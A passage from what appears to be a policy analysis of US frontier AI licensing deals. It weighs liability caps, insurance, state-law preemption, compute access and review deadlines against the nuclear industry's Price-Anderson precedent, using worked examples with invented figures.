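In this example, which uses invented figures, the developer can pay $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. Any loss above $1 billion counts as a Critical AI Occurrence, and the developer pays the first $1 billion itself. Insurance covers the rest up to a cap of $50 billion, and the government pays everything above that.

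| Loss | Ordinary liability alone | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small: $20 million | Developer $20 million | Developer $20 million |
| Large: $30 billion | Developer $10 billion; victims bear $20 billion | Developer $1 billion; insurers $29 billion |
| Extreme: $400 billion | Developer $10 billion; victims bear $390 billion | Developer $1 billion; insurers $49 billion; government $350 billion |

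The three layers leave victims much better off, but taxpayers may be worse off if the fees don't cover the government's risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Trout answers that governments always end up helping after a disaster, so they might as well charge for it in advance. This is convincing for losses a government could pay for, but, as Trout admits, no government could compensate anyone for human extinction.

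### Does a cap make developers careless?

The main objection to a liability cap is that it removes the incentive to be careful that companies get from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Courts can demand more care than is usual in an industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats had none. They add that a cap does nothing to limit the danger itself, but they think the promise of one could persuade developers to adopt strict safety standards.

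Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap set well above what the developer could pay, with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake. Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects it would just make them do less.

To test this reply with the invented example, suppose the extreme loss has a chance of one in 1,000 each year, and $100 million a year of safety work would halve it. The work would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows how much the developer would save, assuming courts always made it pay and insurers cut their premiums in line with the risk.

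| Rule | Developer that can pay $10 billion | Developer that can pay $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no cap | $5 million | $200 million |
| Cap and insurance, flat government fee | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cap and insurance, government fee based on risk | $200 million | $200 million |

Trout is right about the smaller developer, which has more reason to be careful with the cap than without it. The larger developer would do the safety work under ordinary liability, but under a cap with a flat fee it would lose money by doing it. The leading developers, which are seeking valuations above $1 trillion, now look more like the larger one. A company that size could probably pay for a $30 billion accident, even though its valuation is not cash and would fall sharply after a disaster.

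A liability cap well above what one of the richest developers could pay would require more than a trillion dollars of insurance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think cover in the billions for AI agents is achievable by 2030 if the industry works together. For the richest developers, Congress would do better to require insurance without capping their liability. That would preserve their incentive to be careful, but it would also remove most of the benefit meant to be offered in exchange for licensing.

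The arrangement then depends on how the government sets its fee. The nuclear fee was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower it by running the plant more safely, as Trout points out. Trout wants to set the AI fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts whose answers turn out to be more common than predicted are paid the most. In theory, an expert earns the most by answering honestly if most others do too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could exclude a company's answers when setting that company's fee.

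Even if experts answer the survey honestly, they can still be wrong. In 1957, WASH-740 reported expert estimates of the odds of a major reactor accident that differed by a factor of 10,000. In the example, disagreement on that scale would put the fee anywhere from $35,000 to $350 million a year. The method is still better than a flat fee, because even a rough price can reward a company for a clear improvement.

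Trout would use some of the fees to top up safety research projects that several developers support, with larger top-ups for projects that have more contributors. This could help because each developer would otherwise prefer to let a rival pay for research that everyone can use. Trout also wants the scheme to expire or shift more risk to companies over time. Price-Anderson was also meant to be temporary, but Congress has repeatedly extended it.

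The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a different way to deal with losses too big for anyone to pay. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that suggested a much larger danger, so developers would pay for the risk before the catastrophe happened. Trout objects that this would need a major change in tort law, that juries would have to guess how small accidents relate to large ones, and that companies might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. These are serious problems, but Weil's plan would use evidence from real accidents instead of the opinion that Trout's fee would depend on.

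### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers can also make a developer safer by inspecting it. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for reactors, sends engineers to plants and shares its recommendations with owners. Another insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive lost his job.

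Insurance does not always improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) collects cases in which insurers set safety rules and paid for research, and others in which they underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Insurance also encourages carelessness, a problem known as moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that carelessness.

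Trout finds that insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Insurers might also correct for overconfident founders and for companies that neglect safety in a race for market share. For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring with their own subsidiaries. A requirement that also covered routine losses would do less good, because insurers would compete on price and have little reason to study the worst risks.

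The analysis is careful. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but it did not pay for the study. The nuclear record supports inspections better than the financial side of the scheme, because no American reactor accident has cost enough to draw on the other owners' contributions. A mutual of AI developers would also have few members. In 2025, the owners of 95 reactors were responsible for $15 billion of contributions. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match that, and one disaster could damage all their businesses.

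Insurers are not ready to cover AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that most insurance for agents is accidental, because older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Past claims are a poor guide to prices when the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. More than 80 per cent of business use depends on three companies' models, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of policyholders. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by developers, special liability rules, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

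### One federal standard in place of state laws

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal system exists, but to leave other subjects, such as child protection and electricity, to the states. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework. It also wants the override to cover only the functions that Congress expressly took over, and to leave people free to sue under state law.

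The AEC already had licensing rules and staff when Congress gave reactor manufacturers a single federal safety standard in 1959. CAISI would start with less in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most of what OpenAI's system requires does not exist yet.

Congress could offer developers a federal licensing law that overrides state AI laws. The best reason to be wary of this offer is that if the override began the day the law passed, there could be years in which nobody enforced either state or federal law. To prevent that, the override could begin only when the federal agency had its money, staff and rules, and lapse if Congress stopped funding the agency.

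As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI regulations. In late 2025, President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found six months later that they were increasingly doing so.

Several members of Congress have tried to combine federal AI rules with an override of state laws. In June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft by a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a federal system for frontier AI with a legal basis for CAISI. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about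 the dangers of advanced AI.

The two sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a press release on Capitol Releases. Congressman Peters, another backer, still described it as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. By December, Trahan's bill had no Republican sponsor and would leave stronger state laws in place.

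The Senate draft reported in September comes closest to a direct trade, since it pairs a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Stan writes that John Thune, the Republican leader, was negotiating it with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also give developers a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators had not published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

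### Contracts, computing power and electricity

The federal government is a large customer. OpenAI proposes that agencies ban frontier models from government devices unless the models have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse to buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. This would cost little and not need a general licensing law. But a company could ignore the rule if it cared more about the much larger private market.

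OpenAI also wants the government to invest in computing power, energy and infrastructure. A government could reserve some of this for licensed developers, for example by leasing them federal land or time on public computers. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the AEC's demonstration programme, whose aid mattered most to reactors of unfamiliar design, which soon closed. But utilities needed persuading to build reactors at all, whereas AI developers are already building as fast as they can. Government money would mean little to them, but they might greatly value a quick connection to the electricity grid.

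People who live near data centres may object. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, points to higher demand for energy and water and strain on local infrastructure, and opposes subsidies for projects that push their costs onto communities and taxpayers. A licensing deal could make this worse, since the whole public would get the safety benefit but a few towns would bear the burden. The government could partly answer the objection by making developers pay for their own power supply.

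### Secret information and permission to cooperate

Developers cannot easily find out which foreign spies are trying to steal their models or which terrorists are interested in biological weapons. Anthropic wants governments and AI companies to share this kind of intelligence with each other, and would support trials in which government agencies help test a developer's defences. OpenAI wants security agencies to lend CAISI their experts and data, and to have CAISI given access to classified computers, which would help developers indirectly by making the tests better.

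The AEC's access permits gave companies secret reactor data that helped them enter the business. Threat intelligence is less valuable to AI developers, because they already have the technology. Receiving it also requires security clearances, so a company with many foreign researchers might reasonably decide that the briefings are not worth it.

Both developers also want legal protection when they work together on safety. Competition law makes companies nervous about sharing information with rivals, even about a jailbreak that works on all their models. Anthropic asks for exemptions that would let developers share threat intelligence, jailbreak data and ways of checking customers. Roll Call reports that the Great American AI Act draft would have extended until fiscal year 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

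The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations collects lessons from each plant and passes them to the others, which shows how useful it can be for companies to share safety information. But rivals who meet to discuss safety may also agree to delay products or keep out a competitor. Congress could limit the antitrust exemption to a list of subjects and let the Justice Department read the minutes of their meetings. An agreement to slow down AI development would need separate approval because it could be both the most important safety measure and the most profitable cartel.

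### Deadlines and unlicensed rivals

A company can plan around a slow review more easily than an unpredictable one. OpenAI wants a legal deadline for CAISI's tests and the right to release a model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment. Reactor builders had no such protection, and their average wait for a construction permit more than tripled between 1966 and 1970.

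OpenAI's rule would protect companies from that, but it would also let Congress disable the tests by underfunding the agency. A developer might also benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly. A safer rule would pause the deadline while the agency waited for information. If the agency still missed the deadline, the company could get its fee back and take the case to a judge.

Licensed companies also need assurance that unlicensed rivals will not take their customers. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The Atomic Energy Act provided this assurance by making it illegal to run a private reactor without a licence. An AI law could likewise require a licence from any company, including a foreign one, that sells access to large models in the United States. It could do little about models that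 anyone can download, and a ban on foreign models would protect American companies from competition even if those models were not dangerous.

### Which offers could the government take back?

A benefit that a company would keep even if it broke the licensing law may help Congress pass that law, but it gives the company no reason to comply afterwards. The table compares the offers on this point.

| Offer | Could the government withdraw it from one company? | Who else would suffer |
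|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Yes, for later models | Victims, if they lost the insurance too |
| One federal standard | Only if Congress limits it to licence holders | Customers in states with conflicting rules |
| Federal contracts | Yes | Agencies that use the model |
| Leased computing power | Yes | Few people |
| Land and grid connections | Hardly, once the data centre is running | Local workers and suppliers |
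| Threat intelligence and security help | Only future help | Everyone, if somebody stole the model |
| Permission to cooperate on safety | Yes | Rivals who would miss its warnings |
| Review deadlines | Yes | Customers waiting for the next model |
| Protection from unlicensed rivals | Yes, with the licence itself | Everyone who uses the model |

Leased computing power and fast reviews look like the best incentives for a government to offer. Developers need both repeatedly, as nuclear utilities needed fuel, and the government could withdraw them without endangering the public. Security help is the worst bargaining tool, because a developer would not believe a threat to withhold it. If the government refused to protect a careless developer's models from theft, it would also harm itself.

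The liability cap needs particular care. If a breach of the licence cancelled the insurance, victims would lose their compensation in the cases where the developer had behaved worst. The government could instead pay victims in full and then recover the money from the developer. This would restore some of the incentive to prevent harm that a cap takes away, at least for a developer rich enough to repay.

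Revoking the licence is the strongest penalty and the hardest to use. Regulators would hesitate to cut off all of a model's users, as happened with Anthropic's in June, over a late report or a poor test, so they would need smaller penalties. Fines and slower reviews would be more believable threats, as would a temporary ban on releasing new models, which Anthropic proposes.

### Small firms and open-weight models

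Most of these plans would exempt small firms. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds exclude nearly all start-ups, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say it concentrates on the largest developers. But Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computing power over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. A small company with a dangerous model would need a licence under that rule, even if it could not afford the tests.

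Trout's indemnity has a threshold for computing power but none for revenue, so it could apply to such a company too. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry but notes that scholars expect a few companies to dominate the industry anyway, which is a weak reason to add to the barriers. Reserving benefits for licence holders would also put start-ups at a further disadvantage, because they would have to compete without the cap, the contracts or the computing power. Congress once made owners of important reactor patents license them to competitors, and an AI law could similarly require licensed developers to share their safety tests and tools. The government could also test small firms' models for free.

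Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can recall the published copies. Trout's liability rule would make the developer alone pay for a catastrophe, even if a stranger had removed the model's safeguards. An insurer could not inspect the stranger or cancel their access, so it would charge a very high premium or refuse coverage. Compulsory insurance could therefore end the release of the most capable open-weight models in the United States, even if no law banned them.

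That might be the right result for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For less dangerous models, it would deprive researchers and small businesses of a cheap alternative to the big companies, while Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs. Congress could avoid this by requiring the insurance only for models that fail a test for specific dangerous abilities. A model would have to take that test before publication, so open-weight models would need prior approval even if models sold as a service did not.
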